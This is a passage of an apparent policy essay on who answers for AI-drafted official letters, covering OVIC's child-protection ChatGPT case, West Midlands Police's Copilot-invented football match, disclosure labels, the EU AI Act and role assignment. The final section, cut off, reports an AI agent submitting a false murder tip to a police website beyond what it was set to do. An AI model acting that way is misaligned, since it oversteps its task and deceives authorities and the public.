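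The worker's report recorded that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' support for the child's development. The worker's team manager reviewed and signed off the report. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the odd language and the weak assessment of risk. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change any decision about the child, but they made the risk look smaller than it was.

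The manager could have caught the contradiction about the doll without looking anything up, because both passages were in the report. OVIC made no separate finding about the manager.

The worker said they had used ChatGPT to save time and present their work more professionally. They had also used it for case notes, two court reports and letters to clients. They told the department they checked the output and removed names before entering anything. OVIC did not accept this, and found it more likely than not that the worker had entered names and other personal details, disclosing them to OpenAI. The worker resigned, which limited what the department could find out.

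#### What the department had not provided

The department argued that it had suitable controls and that the worker had broken several parts of its policy on acceptable use of technology. OVIC looked at what the department itself had done to prevent the problem. Staff had general policies, a code of conduct and online courses on privacy and security. In May 2023 the department had run three sessions that covered the risks of generative AI, but only for managers and leaders, whom it expected to discuss the content with their teams. Other staff had received no training on these tools and no rules about when to use them. The department could block websites but had not blocked ChatGPT.

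OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. In the headline announcing this finding, OVIC called the department "responsible for breaches of privacy".

Colleagues on the worker's team had known about the use of ChatGPT for three or four months, possibly longer, and the worker had shown some of them how to use it. The department then reviewed 796 cases that the unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a strange passage came from ChatGPT or from the poor practice they had also found in the unit, so the true number is uncertain.

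Across the whole department, nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer emailed them in April 2024 to ask how they were using such tools, and ten replied. Some of the others may have feared getting into trouble, and some may have ignored the email. Asking staff was a poor way to find out what they did, which is a warning for Irish departments that rely on staff to obey a ban.

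The department's October 2023 guidance on generative AI required employees to be able to "explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions", and to carry out their own risk assessment before using a tool. OVIC found no evidence that the department had trained them in the skills they needed to do this. The department had held two lunchtime sessions, each attended by at least 500 people, but these were largely about phishing and hackers.

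OVIC concluded that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". It ordered the department to forbid child protection staff from using these tools and to block the tools until 5 November 2026. The department accepted that it had breached both principles and should have done more, but called the case an isolated incident. It also said OVIC had not found any staff using AI to generate content for sensitive work, and OVIC replied that it had.

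#### Who should have answered for the report

The case supports dividing responsibility. The worker knew which passages came from ChatGPT and had the facts to see that the passage about the doll was absurd. The manager had the whole report and approved it. The department controlled training and access, and its failures affected many more documents than this one. The privacy principles bind organisations, so OVIC's finding against the department does not mean the worker was blameless.

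OVIC's findings cover training, rules and website blocks, but not workload. The worker wanted to save time, but OVIC did not examine whether they had too many cases to write each report properly. If the worker did have too many cases, blocking ChatGPT would not remove the reason for using it.

### An invented football match in Birmingham

In October 2025 a council safety group in Birmingham decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group relied mainly on advice from West Midlands Police. On 24 October it received a written report from the force, which said that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. An interviewee from the force said the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Sir Andy Cooke,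 the chief inspector of constabulary, gave this account in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group had decided on the ban eight days earlier. But the group's chair had asked for information robust enough to rely on, and planned to use the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

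It is less clear how many of the report's other errors came from Copilot. Cooke traced only the error about the match to it. Five weeks later, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cited confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. The chair received some AI-generated material in a letter of 10 October, before the group decided on the ban.

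Other errors were human. The force claimed in its report that 5,000 Dutch officers had been on duty in Amsterdam. Its own records showed about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors the true number was 1,200. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The force also claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group.

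All these errors got through because the force had not properly validated the report. Some of the material had bypassed its intelligence structure, and the commander in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. Cooke thought the force had been too ready to believe evidence against the fans and should have challenged its own recommendation more. A basic check of the fixture list would have caught the invented match, whether it came from Copilot or an unreliable website.

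#### What the chief constable told Parliament

On 1 December 2025 Guildford told the committee that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this and apologise. On 14 January the Home Secretary told MPs that the force's misleading communications included what he had told the committee (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

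The force also apologised publicly and suspended Copilot, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). Guildford stepped down that month. He received £57,800 on his departure, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*.

The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told Guildford about it. By 6 January others in the force knew, but he did not. The committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks before he gave his second wrong answer, so he had a clear reason to find out. A minister who signs an AI-drafted letter could face the same difficulty if an MP asks where a sentence came from and the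 official who knows says nothing.

#### Who is under investigation

The IOPC, which investigates alleged police misconduct in England and Wales, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford and four others. These are allegations, and the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

| Person | Main allegation | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member who researched the match | Took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings | Gross misconduct |
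| Senior officer who led work on the report | Failed to ensure that it was accurate | Gross misconduct |
| Guildford | Failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report | Gross misconduct |
| Senior officer who oversaw the operation | Was not diligent enough and lacked impartiality | Misconduct |
| Another senior officer | Inadequate oversight of the report and unbalanced references to fans | Misconduct |

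The IOPC has made allegations against senior officers as well as the researcher who used Copilot, and the most senior officer faces one as serious as the researcher's. A strict crumple-zone reading might predict that the researcher would take all the blame. The allegations roughly match what each person could control. The researcher was best placed to know that a claim came from AI and to warn colleagues, while the senior officers had the authority to send the report back for checking.

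Whether the researcher deserves serious punishment depends partly on what the force had done to prepare them. If it had clearly forbidden Copilot and explained why, the case against them is much stronger than if the tool was on their computer without instructions. The researcher could also reasonably have expected someone else to check the material before it went to the safety group, but that would not excuse staying silent after learning that the match was false.

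Different parties came under scrutiny in the two cases, partly because different bodies investigated them. OVIC was enforcing organisations' duties, while the IOPC is examining individuals' conduct. Cooke, who inspects police forces, criticised the force's command structure and record keeping, and stressed that he was not investigating individual officers. An office that sends every complaint about an AI-drafted letter to its disciplinary team will probably learn much more about the sender than about the briefing pack or the caseload.

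## What recipients are told about AI drafting

The chief constable of West Midlands Police twice told MPs, incorrectly, that AI had not produced the invented football match. Most people who receive an official letter never get the chance to ask whether AI was used. An organisation can tell them by labelling the letter, for example with a sentence at the end that mentions AI.

A label describing who did what in drafting a letter can be false, or true but unhelpful. "AI-assisted" would be accurate both for a letter that an official wrote and a chatbot shortened, and for one that a tool wrote in full from a pasted email. The mother appealing for a school place could not tell from that label whether anyone had looked up her deadline, which is probably what she would most like to know.

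### What people preferred in 2023

The Department for Transport commissioned early research on this, published as *Using AI in consultations and correspondence*. In July and August 2023, researchers held three-hour workshops in London, Newport and Glasgow with 71 members of the public. They also interviewed ten people who had recently written to a public body or answered a consultation, and nine who worked for transport organisations that regularly deal with the department.

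After discussing how AI might draft the department's letters, participants saw three possible labels.

| Label | Reaction | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped to draft the reply "to improve efficiency", and it "has been fully checked by a human" | By far the most popular | Somebody compared the facts with their sources and looked for gaps |
| "Developed using AI and reviewed by humans" | Rather cold, with too little context | People reviewed the letter, with any degree of care |
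| "Crafted using AI technology" | Poorly received, because people might think nobody had read their message | A tool produced at least some of the text |

Most participants wanted the department to label AI-drafted letters. Some doubted that labelling mattered, and others worried that mentioning AI could undermine trust even in a correct reply.

The research is better evidence of which wording people like than of how a label affects them. No participant received a real letter, and they had all just spent part of an evening discussing human checks, which may have made them look for a mention of a human in the label. ChatGPT was also less than a year old at the time, and many of them had never used it.

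By using the popular label, the department also commits itself to a standard of checking. A reviewer who has skimmed a draft for a minute has not "fully checked" it, yet the 33 faulty letters a month that got past one-minute checks in the earlier model would all carry the label. The label could even make the errors more harmful, because the mother has less reason to compare "within 20 days" with her refusal letter if the department has told her that somebody already checked. Some workshop participants wanted more reassurance that staff would check properly, and some of the transport organisations had similar doubts.

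By contrast, the first half of the label, "with assistance from AI", understates what the tool did in a lightly steered letter. An office that used the public's favourite wording on such letters could mislead people about what both the AI and the human did.

### Whether disclosure lowers trust

Experiments give some support to the worry that labelling a letter as AI-written reduces trust. In *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch ran some of the first experiments on official correspondence, testing how people react to AI-written replies from legislators. They found that people could respond more favourably to AI replies with human oversight than to generic automatic ones, but a poor AI reply could damage confidence in the legislator. The language models they used are now several generations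 old, so their results are a poor guide to how good a reply would be today. The comparison with generic replies is still relevant because many constituents would otherwise get a form letter.

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were less trusted than people who did not. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect. But trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI, so an organisation that keeps quiet risks a greater loss of trust if, for example, a journalist obtains its chat logs. The experiments covered settings such as a professor using AI to grade work, and the results may differ for official letters.

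The amount of AI help also affects how recipients judge the sender. In *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman asked about 1,100 professionals to judge a supervisor's message of congratulations. When the level of AI help was low, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when it was high. A label that uses the same word for both levels leaves out a difference that readers care about.

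The penalty seems to be smaller when people mainly want information. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University showed patients replies to medical questions, and the patients slightly preferred those drafted by AI. They were a little less satisfied when told that the author was AI rather than a doctor, but more than three-quarters were satisfied either way. A letter about an appeal deadline is more like these medical replies than like a message of congratulations. A reply to somebody whose relative has died in a road accident may be more like the message of congratulations, since its value depends partly on a person having meant it.

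None of these studies examined what happened when a government department labelled its real letters. They also treat lower trust as a harm, but it is harmful only if the letter deserved more trust. If nobody has checked the deadline in the mother's letter, she would do better to trust the letter a little less and look the date up. A useful label would lower trust only in letters that staff barely checked. "AI-assisted" cannot do this, because it appears on letters however carefully staff checked them.

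### Mike Reader's emails

In August 2025, a train passenger disclosed a British MP's use of AI to answer constituents. The passenger, who had worked for an MP, photographed the screen of Mike Reader, the Labour member for Northampton South, through the gap between the seats. The pictures, which went to national newspapers, showed Reader using ChatGPT to refine a reply.

In *I use AI as an MP*, Reader refused to apologise for doing so. He receives more than 500 emails a week, from campaign templates to complicated legal problems, and employs caseworkers to deal with most of them. He wrote that his office uses a closed system, so that OpenAI cannot train its models on the data, and that a human always checks, edits and personalises the reply. The office has given the tool his policies, priorities and "red lines" so that first drafts reflect his views. He pointed out that some MPs have staff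 draft every email and then send the replies as if the MP had written them.

Other MPs objected for different reasons, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative, said that relying on ChatGPT to answer constituents "makes a mockery of the role MPs play", and compared it to using an overseas call centre. Charlotte Nichols, a Labour MP, worried about where constituents' sensitive information would go. She also said that having staff check everything "sounds like more work, not less".

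Better checking would not satisfy Obese-Jecty, who thinks an MP's office should answer constituents itself. But if his concern is that constituents should get their MP's own words, it applies just as much to letters that caseworkers write. Luke Evans, a Conservative who was helping to test Microsoft Copilot in Parliament, made a more useful distinction. He was happy for MPs to use AI for simple tasks but would worry if anyone used it to "outsource either opinions or ideas". Reader meets that test fairly well. He says he supplied the opinions, and he was working on the reply himself when the photographer photographed him, so he steered the system much more than someone who just pastes in a letter and presses run.

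Reader's article discusses safeguards but not whether his constituents should be told about AI drafting. He wrote that almost every comment on the story had been positive, although people who comment on a news story are not a fair sample of the public. In December 2026, Davey was still citing the criticism of Reader, along with a poll in which almost half of respondents did not support MPs using AI in any capacity. A label will not win over people who feel that way, even if it describes the checking truthfully. Davey argues that politicians should be open about the trade-off and ask the public to accept AI at least for replies to mass campaigns. Constituents already complain that those replies are generic, even when their own email was copied and pasted.

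### What the EU's AI Act requires

British MPs can choose whether to label AI-drafted letters, but the European Union's AI Act makes some labels compulsory. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A recent amendment gave some developers until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their existing systems' output, but it did not delay the disclosure duty for published text.

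The European Commission (2026) interpreted these words in guidelines it published that July. Matters of public interest include public administration and services, so a letter about school appeals would qualify by its subject. But "published" means that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read the text, and the Commission lists "private, interpersonal correspondence (for professional purposes)" as an example of unpublished text. Article 50(4) would therefore almost certainly not apply to a letter from an Irish department to one parent about one child.

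It could apply to some of the department's other replies. If the department put its standard answer to a campaign on its website, the text would be public and concern a public matter. The Commission's examples do not settle how to classify an email of the same answer to 5,000 named campaigners, since each copy goes to a particular person but thousands of strangers can read the same words.

#### The exemption for reviewed text

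Even published text needs no label if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has had real control over it.

The Commission requires the review to be done by someone with relevant knowledge, who must examine the substance deliberately and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling does not count, and neither does "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies. An official who asks a chatbot to make an approved text friendlier therefore needs a second review if the new version changes more than the tone.

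Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The Commission wants the person or organisation that holds it to be easy to identify and contact, for example through a website's legal information. One of its examples is a public safety warning that AI generated and an official approved, for which the civil protection agency is responsible. The agency can issue such a warning without mentioning AI.

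The guidelines are an interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. Organisations that want more certainty can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. The code includes a commitment on human review of published text. The Commission also offers icons for labelling AI-generated content. A department could choose to put one on its letters, but a general AI icon would have the same weakness as "AI-assisted".

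#### Letters that AI sends by itself

Article 50(1) of the Act is more relevant to individual letters. It requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission counts AI agents that manage correspondence among these systems, and wants them to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. One acceptable method is a label at the top of each email.

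This rule does not cover staff who use AI to help them write to the public. Nor does it cover AI text in a service that mixes human and AI replies, if humans have "properly reviewed and sent" the text and the recipient is dealing mainly with humans. It is not enough that a human could step in. An agent that answers a department's mailbox has to identify itself if an official can look through the outgoing messages but usually does not.

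A lightly steered letter falls somewhere in between. A human official sends it, but may have spent only 40 seconds reviewing it. The Commission does not define "properly" for letters. If it meant the same standard as for published text, many quick checks would fail, and the department could no longer be sure that its letters were outside the rule. A court might equally decide that any official who reads and sends a letter is the one communicating. Either way, the EU's rules on labels, like the British rules on automated decisions, depend on how much the human actually did.

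### Labels that show how much a person did

If the amount of human work matters, senders could state it in a label. In his August 2026 essay *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence*, the technologist Rajiv Pant describes such a system, which he built for his own messages.

He took the idea from senior executives he had worked with, who had four levels of involvement in their mail. They wrote some messages personally and dictated others. For a third group they gave only a direction, such as to decline an invitation warmly, and staff wrote the message. They never saw the fourth group. In the offices he observed, none of these letters carried a disclaimer, because people regarded the staff as a trained extension of the executive's judgment.

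Pant gives two reasons for not simply copying this practice with AI. Some messaging services already tag messages sent by an agent, so recipients may find out anyway. AI agents also sometimes invent facts, which experienced staff almost never did. If an invented detail went out as his own writing, people would also have less trust in the messages he wrote himself. He therefore labels messages according to whose words they contain.

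| Who chose the words | Who sends the message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pant, perhaps after editing an AI draft | Pant | None |
| Pant, by writing, dictating or editing | His AI agent | He wrote it with his agent |
| His AI agent, following his instructions | His AI agent | The agent handled it, and he reads every reply |

The main rule is that senders may claim in a label only what happened, and should claim less when in doubt. Pant tried to write a version of "I wrote this" for messages he had not read, but every attempt contradicted itself. His software blocks a message unless there is a fresh record of the required checks for that exact text.

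Pant first tried labels that described which checks a message had been through. He gave up because they became too complicated and, he thought, gave recipients information they didn't want. But participants in the Department for Transport's workshops liked the label that described the checking best. The difference probably comes from the kind of mail. A colleague who gets a message from Pant wants to know whether the words are his. The mother does not know the official who signs her letter and does not much care whose words they are, but she needs the deadline to be right.

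An office would also need plainer wording than Pant's symbols. He expects regular correspondents to learn them after two or three messages, but many people write to a department only once. The table below adapts his idea for official letters, with invented labels that cover both how the AI was steered and how the letter was checked.

| What happened | Single label | Graded label |
|---|---|---|
| The official supplied the facts and the position, and checked the result | AI-assisted | I decided what this letter should say and checked it. AI helped with the wording. |
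| The official pasted in the email, then compared the draft with the current rules | AI-assisted | AI drafted this letter. I checked its facts against the current rules. |
| The official pasted in the email and read the draft once | AI-assisted | AI drafted this letter. I read it but did not check its facts. |
| The system replied by itself | AI-assisted | An AI system wrote and sent this reply. Nobody read it first. |

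Few managers would send out a letter with the third label, and "AI-assisted" lets them avoid saying how the letter was produced. Their reluctance is a good argument for having the third label, because an office that would be embarrassed to admit how it produced a letter should probably change how it handles such letters.

Busy senders may pick the more flattering second label whatever they did. Following Pant's rule of claiming less, the tool could start every letter at the third label and move it up only when the sender records which source they checked. An auditor could later test that record. A sender with 200 letters a day may not have time for this, but in that case the third label is accurate. Graded labels also require more attention from readers, and nobody appears to have tested whether people who receive official letters would notice the difference between "read" and "checked".

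### When a letter needs no label

Pant does not label AI-assisted messages that he has made his own and sends himself. A public body could do the same when a named person has adopted the text. To adopt it, that person must not only sign the letter but also have read the incoming one, agree with the position, have checked the facts and be able to explain each sentence without consulting the tool.

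At least as much human judgment goes into such a letter as went into most ministerial letters before AI, and departments did not add a note to those saying that an official had written them. If the named person can answer for every sentence, the recipient can do little with the knowledge that software produced the first draft. Labelling the letter as AI-drafted could also do harm, because a recipient who distrusts AI might ignore a correct deadline, and a careless sender might treat the label as a ready excuse for mistakes. The EU exempts published text from labelling on similar grounds, provided a competent person has reviewed the substance and somebody accepts responsibility.

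One serious objection is that recipients cannot see whether anyone really adopted the letter, so an office could claim that someone had done so for everything it sends. Another is that people may feel deceived if they learn later that AI drafted a letter, even if the letter was right. Schilke and Reimann's evidence suggests that trust falls further when AI use is exposed than when it is disclosed. An office can reduce that risk by explaining on its website how it uses AI and by answering honestly when anyone asks about a particular letter.

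The exception would cover fewer letters than offices might like. It would cover Reader's reply, if he worked on it as he describes, but not the invented letter to the mother, because the official who sent it pasted in her email and let the wrong deadline through. If she rang to ask where "20 days" came from, that official could only say it was in the draft.

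## Assigning roles when the sender has steered lightly

An official who can explain "20 days" only by saying it was in the draft may never have known that explaining it was part of the job. Psychologists call this uncertainty role ambiguity, the opposite of role clarity, and have studied it for more than 50 years. Their research gives some idea of what an office would gain by writing down who does what.

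### What happens when duties are unclear

In *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (1970), Rizzo, House and Lirtzman developed the questionnaire that most later researchers used. To measure role ambiguity, people rate how far they agree with statements such as knowing what their responsibilities are and how much authority they have. Other questions measure role conflict, where the demands of a job are incompatible. Managers' answers showed that ambiguity and conflict are separate problems. QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a summary of this research, adds role overload, or having too much to handle.

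A correspondence officer could easily face role ambiguity, role conflict and role overload. An officer who does not know whether "check the draft" means reading it or verifying it has an ambiguous role. If a manager then explains that it means verifying every fact, but still expects 200 letters a day, role conflict and overload replace the ambiguity, and a clear list of duties would not help with those.

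*A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) combined results from 96 articles. The table shows the correlations between role ambiguity and some of the outcomes the paper examined. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none. The corrected figures allow for imperfect questionnaires and for samples in which people's answers varied too little.

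| Outcome | People studied | Average correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension or anxiety | 7,570 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| General job satisfaction | 10,489 | −0.30 | −0.46 |
| Wanting to leave | 4,974 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Performance, rated by the employee | 1,312 | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| Performance, rated by others | 3,320 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Performance, measured objectively | 1,330 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

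People with unclear roles tended to be more anxious and less satisfied, and to think they were doing worse. But their work was only slightly worse on objective measures, and that difference could have been due to chance. A later review by Tubré and Collins (2000) found a somewhat stronger link with performance, a correlation of about −0.21. Most of the early studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether unclear duties caused the anxiety or anxious people found their duties less clear. None of this research measured errors in official letters.

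The case for assigning roles therefore rests more on fairness to staff and being able to find out what went wrong than on evidence that it prevents mistakes. An office could measure the effect on its own staff by giving them a newer six-item questionnaire, one of the Occupational Health Psychology Lab's *Role Stressor Scales*, before and after changing their duties.

Jackson and Schuler also found that roles tended to be clearer where there were more written rules and procedures, with a corrected correlation of −0.49 between formalisation and ambiguity. Ambiguity had a correlation of −0.58 with feedback from other people and −0.55 with taking part in decisions. The results varied a lot between studies, so the ranking of these three factors may not mean much. Still, an officer who hears each month which of their letters failed an audit will probably understand the job better than one who has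 only read a description of it.

### What the standards ask for

Two widely used standards call for organisations to define roles for AI. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for voluntary use. It calls for accountability structures in which people are "empowered, responsible, and trained". Under its provision Govern 2.1, roles and lines of communication for managing AI risks should be documented and clear throughout the organisation. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that distinguish the roles of the people who oversee AI systems. In accompanying guidance, NIST warns that risk management will be less effective if people lack clear information about responsibilities and chains of command, and that it can become subjective without policies.

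ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI, and an organisation can pay an auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for relevant roles and to tell people about them. Other parts cover how staff can report concerns and how to divide responsibilities between an organisation and its suppliers.

NIST's comparison of the two documents matches Govern 2.1 with the ISO clause on roles, and also with the clauses on resources, competence, awareness and communication. This is sensible, because giving someone a duty to verify letters achieves little if they lack the time or knowledge to do it.

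Both standards apply to every kind of AI system, so neither specifies who should look up a deadline. An office could probably satisfy an undemanding auditor with a chart containing the words "staff review all outputs". To be useful for letters, the chart has to list each check separately, and the office needs a principle for assigning them.

### Answering for what one could know and change

A reasonable principle is that people should answer for what they could know and change. It combines the knowledge and control that most accounts of responsibility require. What people could know has to include what they could have found out, but only with the time, sources and training they had.

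Some people know about a fault but cannot correct it. Colleen Taylor, for example, warned her managers about Robodebt. Under the rule, an officer in her position answers for reporting the fault, and whoever receives the report answers for what happens next. The rule works only if staff know where to send reports, which is a good reason to follow the ISO standard on this point.

The rule only helps an office decide whose work to examine and whose to change. It does not affect a minister's duty to explain a wrong letter to Parliament, or what the organisation owes the person who received it. Occasionally nobody will be at fault under the rule, for example if a well-tested tool makes a mistake so rare that no reasonable check would have found it, but the office still has to correct the letter.

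Once a complaint has arrived, hindsight also makes it easy to think that any competent official would have noticed the word "school" was missing from "20 school days". An office can guard against this by deciding in advance who makes each check.

### The appeal letter at three levels of steering

Take the invented reply to the mother appealing for a school place, and suppose that the sender is also the reviewer. The sender could have steered the draft in three ways:

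- **Full steering.** The sender tells the tool to refer her to her refusal letter for the deadline, explain how to complain to the department about an academy's panel, and promise nothing.
- **A one-line instruction.** The sender types "reassure her that we take this seriously".
- **No steering.** The sender pastes in her email and presses run.

The same three faults appear in the draft each time. The table shows whose work the office should examine first.

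| Fault | Full steering | One-line instruction | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | Sender | Owner of the standard lines | Owner of the standard lines |
| Missing complaint route | Sender | Owner of the standard lines | Owner of the standard lines |
| Unauthorised promise | Sender | Sender | Sender, then system owner |

With full steering, the sender knows what the letter should contain, so all three faults should be easy to see. The sender doesn't need to look anything up to notice that the model has not followed the instructions.

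The one-line instruction does not help with the deadline. The policy team that owns the standard lines should have written one telling parents to check their refusal letter for the date. Neither the tool nor the sender would then have had to supply a number. If the line was there and the tool still produced "20 days", the system owner should have found the problem in testing. The sender also answers for the deadline if they had the appeals code and enough time to consult it.

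The same policy team is mainly responsible for the missing complaint route, because it knows what a reply about appeals has to include and could have listed it. If the team had written a list, the sender would be at fault for ignoring it, or the system owner would be at fault if the tool never displayed it.

The promise to contact the school is different because the sender knows that they have no plan to ring and have asked nobody else to, while the policy team and the developers cannot know this. Even with two minutes for the letter, the sender could have deleted the sentence. The one-line instruction makes their position worse, since asking for reassurance invites this kind of promise. If the sender gave no instruction, the system owner should also explain why the built-in prompt did not tell the model to avoid commitments.

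The official who steered the draft most carefully therefore answers for all three faults, more than the official who pasted in the email. A cautious official might conclude that it is safer to contribute nothing. An office can prevent this by refusing to accept light steering as an excuse unless the office agreed to the light steering in advance.

### Who decides, checks and answers

This table shows one way to divide the work in a department with its own drafting tool. Someone who both checks and sends a letter does the work in the first two rows.

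| Role | Decides | Checks | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | What to tell the tool, and whether the letter goes out | That the reply fits the incoming letter, and that someone will keep any promise | What they added, and faults they had the means to find |
| Reviewer | Whether the draft passes | Facts against a current source, and content against the required list | The checks the office gave them time to make |
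| Signatory | Whether to adopt the letter's position | Sensitive letters personally, and for others that a check took place | The position, before Parliament or another forum |
| Owner of the standard lines | Approved facts and positions, and what each type of reply must include | Lines against current law and policy | Wrong, outdated or missing lines |
| System owner | Search settings, built-in prompt and what the tool may do | Error rates, and drafts after each change to the tool | Recurring faults and missing records |
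| Senior manager | Caseloads, and which letters may use the tool | Audit results and the time reviewers have | Checks that nobody had time to make |
| Supplier | How the model behaves by default, and when to replace it | The product against the contract | Breaches of contract, to the organisation |

Splitting the work like this lets an office give each check to someone who can do it well. Whoever owns the standard lines checks that policies are still current, so a reviewer does not have to guess. But the reviewer has to report a line that looks wrong, and the owner has to reply.

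When an official uses a public chatbot, as in Bellingham, nobody fills several of the roles in this table. The official has to do that work alone, and whoever allowed staff to use ChatGPT this way should answer for the arrangement.

### Three responses to light steering

When a sender gives the AI tool almost no direction, somebody still has to supply the judgment that used to go into drafting. The sender can do this before or after the tool writes the letter, or the organisation can do it once for a whole class of letters, but all three options take time.

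#### Steering the draft first

Before running the tool, the sender can give it the position to take, the facts of the case and any limits. In Joshi and Vogel's experiment, people took about four minutes to write prompts of 50 to 100 words. At that rate, steering 800 letters a month would take about 53 hours. It could take considerably longer if the sender has to look things up, such as whether the mother's school is an academy.

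The sender recovers some of the time spent steering, because someone who already knows the answer can check the draft faster. In Lijo's search model, catching 86% of faults takes twice the average time needed to find one, so each minute off the average saves two minutes of checking. Four minutes of steering would save as much time as it took if it cut the average from five minutes to three. That seems plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it for official letters. Steering may also reduce the number of faults in the drafts, which would make it more worthwhile.

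This suits letters in which the person's circumstances matter, because they are the part that standard lines cannot supply.

#### Checking more afterwards

The sender can run the system without adding anything and then check the draft thoroughly. In the earlier model, ten-minute checks on 800 letters take 120 more hours a month than one-minute checks, and a few faulty letters still go out.

This requires less planning than steering first and lets the sender use the tool without adjusting it, but missing information is still hard to notice. When a letter is unusual and no list of required content covers it, the sender would often do better to decide what the answer should be before reading the draft.

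#### Taking over a class of letters

The organisation can also accept a class of lightly steered letters and answer for them itself. After an audit, a named official would approve the class in writing, specifying which letters it covers, which version of the tool and standard lines the approval applies to, and when it expires. The sender would then only have to confirm that a letter belongs to the class and that nothing in it needs individual attention.

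The main drawback is the time the audit takes. With the threshold in Lijo's example, 352 letters would have to pass without a fault, which would take 117 hours at 20 minutes each. One faulty letter would raise the number needed to about 560. If the class has 200 letters a month, replacing ten-minute checks with one-minute checks saves 30 hours a month, enough to make up for the audit in about four months. With only 20 letters a month, that would take more than three years, and the law or the model would almost certainly change before then.

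An audit also cannot rule out errors. With 200 letters a month, an error rate just under the threshold would mean nearly two faulty letters every month. The organisation should choose letters where a mistake would do little harm, such as acknowledgements or directions to a public web page, and exclude decisions about people and replies to people in distress. A reply to the mother's email would not qualify, because she has a deadline and is worried about the hearing.

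Staff sometimes do something similar informally when they stop checking a type of letter that has never caused trouble. The formal version takes more work, but it requires a particular official to look at the evidence and put their name to the decision.

### One owner for each letter

Dividing the work among seven roles risks letting people shift the blame. When the mother complains, the sender could blame the standard lines, the policy team could blame the search settings, and the system owner could blame the model. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes an academic framework in which this is called a "responsibility cascade", meaning that responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an automated process.

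Every letter should therefore have one named owner. The owner deals with the complaint, gets an explanation from the people in the other roles, makes sure the recipient gets a correction, and reports the fault to whoever can prevent it from happening again. As under the transfer rule for incoming mail, a letter would stay with its owner until a named colleague agreed to take it.

The sender is the natural owner of a letter they steered or checked properly. If the organisation has taken over a class of letters, the natural owner is the official who approved that class.

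SmarterArticles warns that a named owner may simply become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. It cites interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions made by AI systems. It also reports that 72% of an expert panel agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. That is a good reason to name a human, but it doesn't show who that should be.

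The owner of a letter has to account for it to the person who complains, even if the owner did not cause the mistake. The owner needs the authority to make the policy team reply and to stop the tool from sending the same wrong line to the next parent. If a junior officer cannot do both, the office should give ownership to a manager who can.

### When nobody presses send

In 2026, two AI agents sent or published messages that no person had approved. Neither agent was writing for a government department, but both cases test how these roles apply when there is no human sender.

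#### The false murder tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had tasked it with "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages had a form for tips about the case. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description.

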